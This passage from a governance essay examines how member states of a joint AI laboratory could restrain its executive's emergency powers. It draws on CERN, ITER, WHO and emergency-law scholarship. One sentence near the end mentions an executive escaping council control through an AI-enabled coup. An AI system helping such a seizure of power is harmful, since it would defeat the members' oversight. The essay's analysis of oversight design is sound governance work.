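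The council could prepare for such an attack by testing a particular defensive system and approving it in advance for use only on the project's own computers. If an attack began, the executive could then switch the system on without having to judge an unfamiliar model. Any other deployment should require the members' keys, and the executive should never treat losing contact with the council as permission.

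## Whether members keep control of an international executive

The American commanders never used their nuclear authority, so we cannot learn from their record what happens after an official acts. Heads of international organisations have sometimes taken drastic steps with little or no prior approval, and the organisations' members then had to decide whether to accept the action, limit the official's powers, or revoke them.

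### The members' levers at CERN

CERN, the usual model for a joint AI laboratory, leaves daily work to its director-general and the main decisions to its Council. Its *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) makes the director-general chief executive and legal representative for a fixed term. The Council sets policy, approves research programmes and adopts the budget, and the director-general attends its meetings without a vote. The Convention has no emergency clause.

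In 2000 CERN had 20 member states with one vote each. The number that had to agree depended on the decision:

| Decision | Majority | States needed out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decisions | More than half of those voting | 6 at the smallest valid meeting, 11 if all vote |
| The budget | Two-thirds of those voting | 8 at the smallest valid meeting, 14 if all vote |
| Starting or redefining a programme | Two-thirds of all members | 14 |
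| Appointing or dismissing the director-general, or delegating more authority to the office | Two-thirds of all members | 14 |
| Amending the Convention | All members | 20 |

When a decision needs two-thirds of all members, an absent state has the same effect as a vote against. Seven absent or undecided governments could therefore have kept in office a director-general whom the other 13 wanted to dismiss. The rule protects a scientist from being dismissed over a brief quarrel among governments, but it sets a high threshold for removing someone who controls a dangerous technology.

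The Convention also does not specify how many votes the Council needs to withdraw authority it has delegated. A simple majority might be enough, because that is the default rule. But a director-general who wanted to keep the authority could argue that withdrawing it takes the same two-thirds majority as granting it. An AI treaty should specify the threshold, because otherwise this argument would start when members were already trying to restrain the executive.

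The budget is a slower but probably stronger means of control, because seven states can block it if all 20 vote. Blocking it would not stop a director-general who was making a mistake that night, but a director-general who needs 14 votes for next year's budget has good reason to listen to the members.

### Closing LEP

In 2000 CERN's director-general, Luciano Maiani, closed the laboratory's main particle collider, LEP, against the wishes of many of its physicists. CERN had planned to shut LEP that September and use its 27-kilometre tunnel for a more powerful machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). But that summer, one of LEP's four experiments recorded a few collisions that might have produced the Higgs boson, a long-sought particle linked to the mechanism that gives other particles mass.

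On 14 September 2000, CERN extended LEP's run until 2 November, according to CERN Courier's *LEP gets a stay of Higgs execution* (2000). At the end of October a second experiment reported another possible Higgs, and physicists asked to run LEP for another year. That extension would have required CERN to stop excavating for the LHC and pay penalties to its contractors. Maiani and Cashmore (2022), in *Higgs10*, put the total cost at about 120 million Swiss francs. Roger Cashmore was then CERN's research director.

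On 3 November the committee that oversaw the LEP experiments judged the evidence inconclusive. By the next day Maiani, who led CERN's executive, had written to the chair of another scientific committee that he would not risk a further year. On 8 November, six days after the run ended, he announced that LEP had shut down for good (CERN, *LEP shuts down after eleven years of forefront research*, 2000). A committee of the Council, where the member governments are represented, endorsed his decision nine days later, on 17 November.

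Maiani recalls that two other scientific bodies also found the evidence inconclusive, but the experts may have been more divided than his account suggests. The New York Times' *Far From Florida, a Cliffhanger Recount in Physics* included an unconfirmed report that one of these bodies had split nine to nine. According to Swissinfo, 1,400 people signed a document opposing LEP's closure. Physics World's *CERN split over collider closure* (2000) reported that LEP researchers found Maiani's scientific reasons unconvincing.

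The Council's committee acknowledged these divisions. It supported Maiani, the director-general, "in the absence of a consensus to change the existing programme", according to CERN Courier's *The final curtain falls on LEP* (2001). The existing programme was to close LEP, so disagreement among the experts favoured him. If the plan had been to run LEP through 2001, the same disagreement might have kept it open.

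The members kept control of the irreversible step, dismantling LEP. Maiani could switch the collider off, but he had to ask the Council to confirm in December that dismantling could start. Until then, the members could in principle have ordered another year of running. This resembles the arrangement proposed earlier for AI, in which the executive may halt a run but the council decides on any irreversible step.

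Maiani was probably right about the physics. In 2012 the LHC found the Higgs at a mass of about 125 GeV (a unit of particle mass and energy). LEP's collisions reached 209 GeV and normally had to produce a second particle of about 91 GeV as well, which left at most 118 GeV for the Higgs. But he was also carrying out a plan the members had approved years before, so the episode does not show what they would have done if he had defied them.

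### Too many deputies at ITER

ITER, a fusion reactor that seven members are building in southern France, had the opposite problem, because its director-general could not settle technical disputes. In *Pull together for fusion*, a later director-general, Bernard Bigot, blamed the way the members had set up the organisation in 2007. Each member had a deputy director-general who both ran one large department and represented that member.

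Technical decisions required consensus, and changing the design of a component affected some members more than others. Bigot told Nuclear Engineering International that one discussion lasted six years without a definite answer, and that work did not progress in the meantime. In an AI laboratory organised like this, the deputy in charge of the computers might come from the one state that wanted a dangerous run to continue.

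ITER's founding agreement requires a management assessment every two years. The third, in 2013, called the decision-making "ill-defined and poorly implemented". According to Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues*, the assessment warned that the project "could drift out of control" and recommended replacing the director-general, Osamu Motojima, and cutting the number of senior managers by at least half.

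The Council received the assessment on 21 November 2013 (ITER, 2013). In slides for a conference in Washington the next month, Motojima (2013) asked the Council for "more authority and flexibility". On 13 February 2014, 12 weeks after receiving the assessment, the Council unanimously approved reforms in response to every recommendation (ITER, 2014). In March 2015, it appointed Bigot and endorsed an action plan, according to Fusion for Energy's *2014-2015 Progress Report to the Council of the European Union*.

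The central organisation then began to take a more decisive role, but under a different director-general from the one who had asked for more authority. Members of an AI project could likewise strengthen the office while replacing the person who holds it, since a good case for the first does not necessarily justify keeping the current holder. They would need to act faster than ITER's members, who took more than 15 months to get from the assessment to a new director-general. That would be far too long if the head of an AI laboratory were misusing emergency powers.

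The reform improved the planning more than the results. In 2016, a review panel found the new schedule feasible, with the reactor starting in 2025, but thought the project was unlikely to get the extra €4.6 billion it needed, according to Science's *Panel backs ITER fusion project’s new schedule, but balks at cost* (2016). Bigot said the project now had a credible estimate of its schedule and cost, but the reactor did not start in 2025. Fusion reactors are hard to build under any management, so it is difficult to know how much of the delay better governance could have prevented.

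The members kept control of the money when they strengthened the management. After the panel's report, the Council told Bigot to find a way to keep to the schedule within what the seven members could afford. Pressure from the US Congress to leave the project had also helped bring about the reforms. In an AI project, threatening to leave would be less useful in an emergency, because a departing member would lose its vote while the laboratory kept the model.

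### A travel warning without permission

The World Health Organization (WHO) is a clearer case of an executive acting without authority. SARS, a new form of pneumonia, appeared in November 2002, infected 8,096 people and killed 774. Under the health regulations of 1969, the WHO's staff could publish information about an outbreak only with the affected government's approval.

In April 2003 the WHO, led by its director-general, Gro Harlem Brundtland, advised travellers to postpone non-essential trips to Hong Kong and Guangdong province in China. Over the following weeks it extended the warnings to ten areas in Canada, China, Hong Kong and Taiwan. China objected strongly. *International authority and the emergency problematique* (Kreuder-Sonnen, 2019) found no sign that any member state had helped to design or authorise these measures.

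The WHO could not force anybody to stay at home, but people took its warnings seriously. The head of an AI laboratory might have similar influence without formal emergency powers. A public statement that a model was dangerous could lead governments to disconnect it within hours, and a later correction might not restore their trust.

Kreuder-Sonnen argues that the WHO succeeded partly because its warnings harmed only a few states and benefited all the other powerful ones. By the same logic, a director-general would probably get away with stopping a run that only one member wanted, even without clear authority, but probably not with stopping work that every large member was counting on.

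Most governments thought the WHO had handled SARS well. In 2005 they adopted new regulations that let the director-general and an Emergency Committee declare an international health emergency and recommend how states should respond. The WHO used these powers in the influenza pandemic of 2009 and the Zika outbreak of 2016. But its response to Ebola in 2014 was widely considered disappointing, which suggests that an executive with the authority to act will not always do so when needed.

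### Why some emergency powers last

Kreuder-Sonnen counts the WHO's conduct during SARS as a use of *emergency powers*, in which an organisation widens its own discretion or overrides the rights of those it governs, and argues that the crisis made this necessary. Afterwards the power may become permanent, which he calls a ratchet effect, or opponents may force a rollback.

E-International Relations' *International Organizations' Emergency Powers* argues that the outcome depends on which side can persuade governments, courts and the public. Supporters of emergency measures argue that the danger continues and the measures work, which is more persuasive when people still fear the crisis. Opponents argue that the measures are unnecessary, ineffective or too harsh, and their case is stronger when individuals' basic rights have clearly been harmed.

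| Emergency power | What happened to it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council imposes anti-terrorism laws on every state (2001) | The Council did the same again in 2004, 2014 and 2017 | Fear of terrorism lasted, and the laws restricted states rather than named people |
| UN Security Council blacklists terror suspects | The Council gradually accepted limits | Fear had faded, and suspects had no legal remedy |
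| WHO issues travel warnings during SARS (2003) | Members wrote the powers into law in 2005 | The response appeared to have worked |
| WHO takes emergency measures against swine flu | Members restricted its authority | A backlash against its handling of the pandemic |
| European institutions and the IMF set conditions for rescue loans (from 2010) | A treaty amendment made strict conditions permanent | Powerful creditor states wanted them, and a court upheld them |

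The two Security Council cases are the most informative comparison. The United States and most of the other permanent members wanted to keep both powers, so both should have survived unchanged if the power of states alone decided the outcome. But the theory is hard to test, because it is easy to call an argument persuasive after it has won. Kreuder-Sonnen has applied it to six cases, and he says emergency powers are likely to last, with many exceptions.

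His 2019 article also gives a simpler reason why powers last: international organisations find it hard to repeal anything. If a change needs unanimity or a large majority, the few members who benefit from a power can block its repeal.

Organisations can also make a new power look ordinary. Monika Heupel examines the Security Council's 2004 law on weapons of mass destruction in the essay collection *Emergency Politics After Globalization* (Heupel, Koenig-Archibugi and colleagues, 2021). The Council worked with established agencies, copied reporting procedures that governments already knew, and did not punish states that deliberately ignored the law. This gave critics less reason to keep objecting. The head of an AI laboratory could similarly win over a doubtful member by offering that member's scientists early access to a new model.

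If Kreuder-Sonnen is right, an AI executive is most likely to gain lasting power after using its existing power well. A director-general who stopped a run just before a disaster would be in a strong position to ask for longer halts, or for authority over laboratories outside the project, because people would still fear the danger and the costs would fall mainly on companies and states. A false alarm that disabled hospital systems would be more likely to lead to new limits on the executive.

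Members can keep control of a power even after it becomes permanent. Governments debated the WHO's new powers and formally adopted them, though some grudgingly. By contrast, the Security Council's power to legislate grew through repeated use, and the many states that objected in 2004 could not stop it. Members of an AI project should therefore insist that an emergency measure never sets a precedent, and that any permanent change goes through the ordinary procedure for amending the treaty.

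### Whether to write the powers down

The SARS case suggests that leaving emergency powers out of a treaty, as some governments might prefer, may not stop an executive from acting in an emergency. Kreuder-Sonnen observes that international organisations rarely have rules for emergencies, so when they do act, they tend to act informally and without agreed limits.

Kreuder-Sonnen (2023), in *Does Europe Need an Emergency Constitution?*, considers whether the European Union could reduce these problems by regulating emergency action in advance. Germany's experience with Covid-19 offers some support for this approach. Its governments restricted people's rights under an existing law on infectious diseases, and courts could check each restriction against that law and sometimes overturned one.

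The usual objection is that officials who have emergency powers will find reasons to use them. The American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman, who supports an emergency constitution, recognises that leaders might invoke special powers in moderate crises that ordinary law could have handled. *Constitutionalizing the EU in an age of emergencies* (2022) recommends making executive power simpler and more democratic at all times, so that leaders already face a critical public when a crisis arrives.

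For an AI laboratory, the objection is weak if the executive can order only short halts, since an unnecessary halt does little harm. It is much stronger if the executive has a general authority to do whatever an emergency requires, since each use would also expand what people thought the authority allowed.

### Sunset clauses and rising majorities

Under a sunset clause, a power expires unless its supporters win a vote to renew it, which reverses the advantage that voting rules otherwise give to an existing power. How well the clause works depends on who has to agree to the renewal.

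The Brennan Center's *Emergency Powers* explains that under the US National Emergencies Act, a declared emergency expires after a year unless the president renews it. The person who holds the powers can therefore extend them. Congress was also supposed to consider ending each emergency every six months, and could originally end one without the president's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled legislative vetoes of this kind unconstitutional, so Congress now needs two-thirds of both houses to end an emergency that the president wants to continue.

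Parliamentary votes on renewal have not ended Israel's state of emergency, which began when the country was founded in 1948. Parliament can renew it every year by simple majority, and according to *Permanent Emergency*, renewal has become routine. The thirty-day clause in Scher and colleagues' draft is better protected because either government can withhold approval.

A treaty could instead forbid renewal after a certain point. Ackerman describes how the Roman Republic limited a dictator to six months in office and barred the appointing official from choosing himself. About ninety men held the office over three centuries, and none stayed past his term. Poland's constitution limits a state of emergency to 90 days, with one extension of 60 days. Ackerman objects that this kind of limit ends emergency powers even if the danger continues, which tempts officials to break the law.

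He proposes instead to require a larger majority for each extension of an emergency. The executive could act alone for one week, or at most two if the legislature was not in session. A simple majority could then approve the emergency for two or three months. The next table applies his thresholds to a council with twelve equal votes.

| Extension | Share required | Votes needed out of 12 | Members who can end it by refusing |
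|---|---|---|---|
| First two or three months | More than half | 7 | 6 |
| Next two months | 60 per cent | 8 | 5 |
| Following two months | 70 per cent | 9 | 4 |
| Each later extension | 80 per cent | 10 | 3 |

The rule should affect behaviour from the beginning. Members can support an emergency in its first week without fearing that it will last for years, and an executive who will soon need ten votes has a reason not to offend anyone. An AI treaty would need much shorter stages. The executive might act alone for three days, and each extension might last one week, so that after about a month, continuing the emergency would require an 80 per cent majority.

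The rule would work less well with weighted votes. In MacAskill's scheme the United States holds 52 per cent, so it could grant the first extension alone. The nine founders together hold 67 per cent, so they could not reach the 70 per cent threshold without other countries. If companies bought the 23 per cent that MacAskill sets aside for sale, and the treaty counted those non-voting shares in the total, the remaining votes would come to at most 77 per cent, and no vote could reach 80 per cent.

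Ackerman designed his rule for government powers such as detention without trial, which are usually safer to let lapse, whereas a halt is usually safer to extend. If keeping a dangerous model switched off required the same majorities, three of twelve members could eventually force a restart by refusing to extend the halt. The treaty should therefore require rising majorities to extend the executive's special authority and use a separate rule for restarting the model. When the authority expired, control would return to the council, but the run would stay stopped until somebody approved a restart.

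Renewal votes can also encourage brinkmanship. Mathias Koenig-Archibugi, another contributor to the collection by Heupel and colleagues, argues that governments bargaining in a crisis tend to leave the main decisions until the last minute to show their resolve. If the executive's authority were about to expire, a government might withhold its vote to obtain a larger share of the computing time. Holding each vote two days before the authority expires would give the other governments time to respond.

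### Courts, reviewers and dismissal

An independent court could in theory restrain an executive that had persuaded most of the members. European judges did this in 2008, when they struck down the EU measures that carried out the UN blacklists. Their ruling came years after the blacklisting began, but it still helped bring about limits because the power to blacklist was a lasting one.

Courts are less reliable while a crisis continues. In 2012, under intense political pressure, the EU's Court of Justice approved the rescue fund for euro-area states. In another case it largely deferred to the European Central Bank's expertise on a programme to buy government bonds. Markus Patberg concludes that an emergency constitution for the EU could be ineffective if it depended on judges to enforce it. Judges would probably be at least as reluctant to contradict AI engineers who considered a model unsafe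 as they were to contradict the central bank.

ITER's assessments suggest that outside experts can be more useful than a court if the treaty requires regular reviews and the council acts on them. But the 2013 assessment was the third, so the first two had evidently not solved the problem. Two years between reviews is also too long in a field that changes as quickly as AI. A joint laboratory could have a permanent review team that reported every quarter and after each emergency measure.

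The members' last resort is to dismiss the director-general, and their chance of succeeding depends heavily on the voting rule. If each of twelve members independently had a 70 per cent chance of supporting a justified dismissal, it would pass 88 per cent of the time under a simple majority rule, 72 per cent under a two-thirds rule and 1.4 per cent under consensus.

Governments might worry that a director-general whom a simple majority could dismiss would be afraid to order unpopular halts. To reduce this fear, the project's rules could let a simple majority suspend the director-general's emergency powers immediately but require two-thirds to end the appointment. The council would also need somebody to take over as soon as the powers were suspended. If the office of director-general is vacant, CERN's Council can appoint an acting head and decide which powers that person has. An AI council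 could choose a deputy in advance and authorize the deputy to keep systems stopped but not to restart them.

Dismissing the executive works only if the staff and the AI systems obey the council. As described earlier, an executive could escape this kind of control through an AI-enabled coup, and none of these voting rules would help after that.

### When only the executive has the evidence

All these remedies assume that members can judge whether an emergency is real. Kreuder-Sonnen points out that executives often have exclusive access to the information that justifies their powers. Opponents then cannot show that the danger has passed, and courts hesitate to overrule people who know more than they do.

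This was a smaller problem in the cases above than it would be in an AI laboratory. CERN's Convention requires the laboratory to publish its results or make them generally available, and hundreds of physicists could challenge Maiani because they understood the LEP data as well as he did. During SARS, doctors and governments could count the patients. At ITER, the public learned of the reviewers' warnings because somebody leaked their summary to the *New Yorker*. In a secret AI project, only a few dozen people in one building might have seen a model misbehave.

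A director-general could mislead the members by exaggerating a danger in order to keep special powers, or by playing it down after promising them a model. Reporting rules and renewal votes mainly guard against exaggeration, because the council cannot vote on a danger that nobody has told it about.

A calculation shows how much independent access to the evidence is worth. Suppose that, as in the earlier example, 5 per cent of alarms are real. After three days of study, an honest director-general declares the danger real in 90 per cent of real alarms and, mistakenly, in 10 per cent of false ones. Members who hear this declaration should put the probability of real danger at 32 per cent. If the director-general always declares the danger real to keep the emergency powers, members learn nothing from the declaration and the probability stays at 5 per cent.

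If a second team of the same accuracy examines the logs separately and agrees with the honest director-general, the probability rises to 81 per cent. This holds only if the two make mistakes independently. A team that read only the director-general's summary would tend to make the same mistakes, so its agreement would raise the probability by much less.

Ackerman considered a similar problem, in which governments conceal abuses to win renewal votes. He would give opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency, with immediate access to all documents. Before each vote, these committees would report to the rest of the legislature, in secret session if necessary. After the emergency, an inquiry with an opposition majority would publish a report within a year.

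An AI council could let the members who most doubt an emergency measure choose some of its inspectors. The inspectors would receive the raw logs at the same time as the director-general. They could observe any meeting but would not run departments, because ITER's deputies created stalemates by both managing the project and representing their governments. Small states could share an inspector if they could not each find a qualified one.

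More inspectors would mean more people who could leak secrets or help somebody steal a model. The project could limit this risk by letting inspectors read logs and request tests without giving them copies of the weights. It could also let any employee write directly to the council, so that the council could learn of dangers the director-general preferred not to report. Staff with security clearances usually cannot take their objections to a newspaper, as CERN's physicists could.

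Even with full access, the inspectors might not understand what they saw. If nobody outside the director-general's staff can confirm the danger by the end of a three-day halt, the members should be very reluctant to extend his or her special authority, even if they decide to keep the model switched off.
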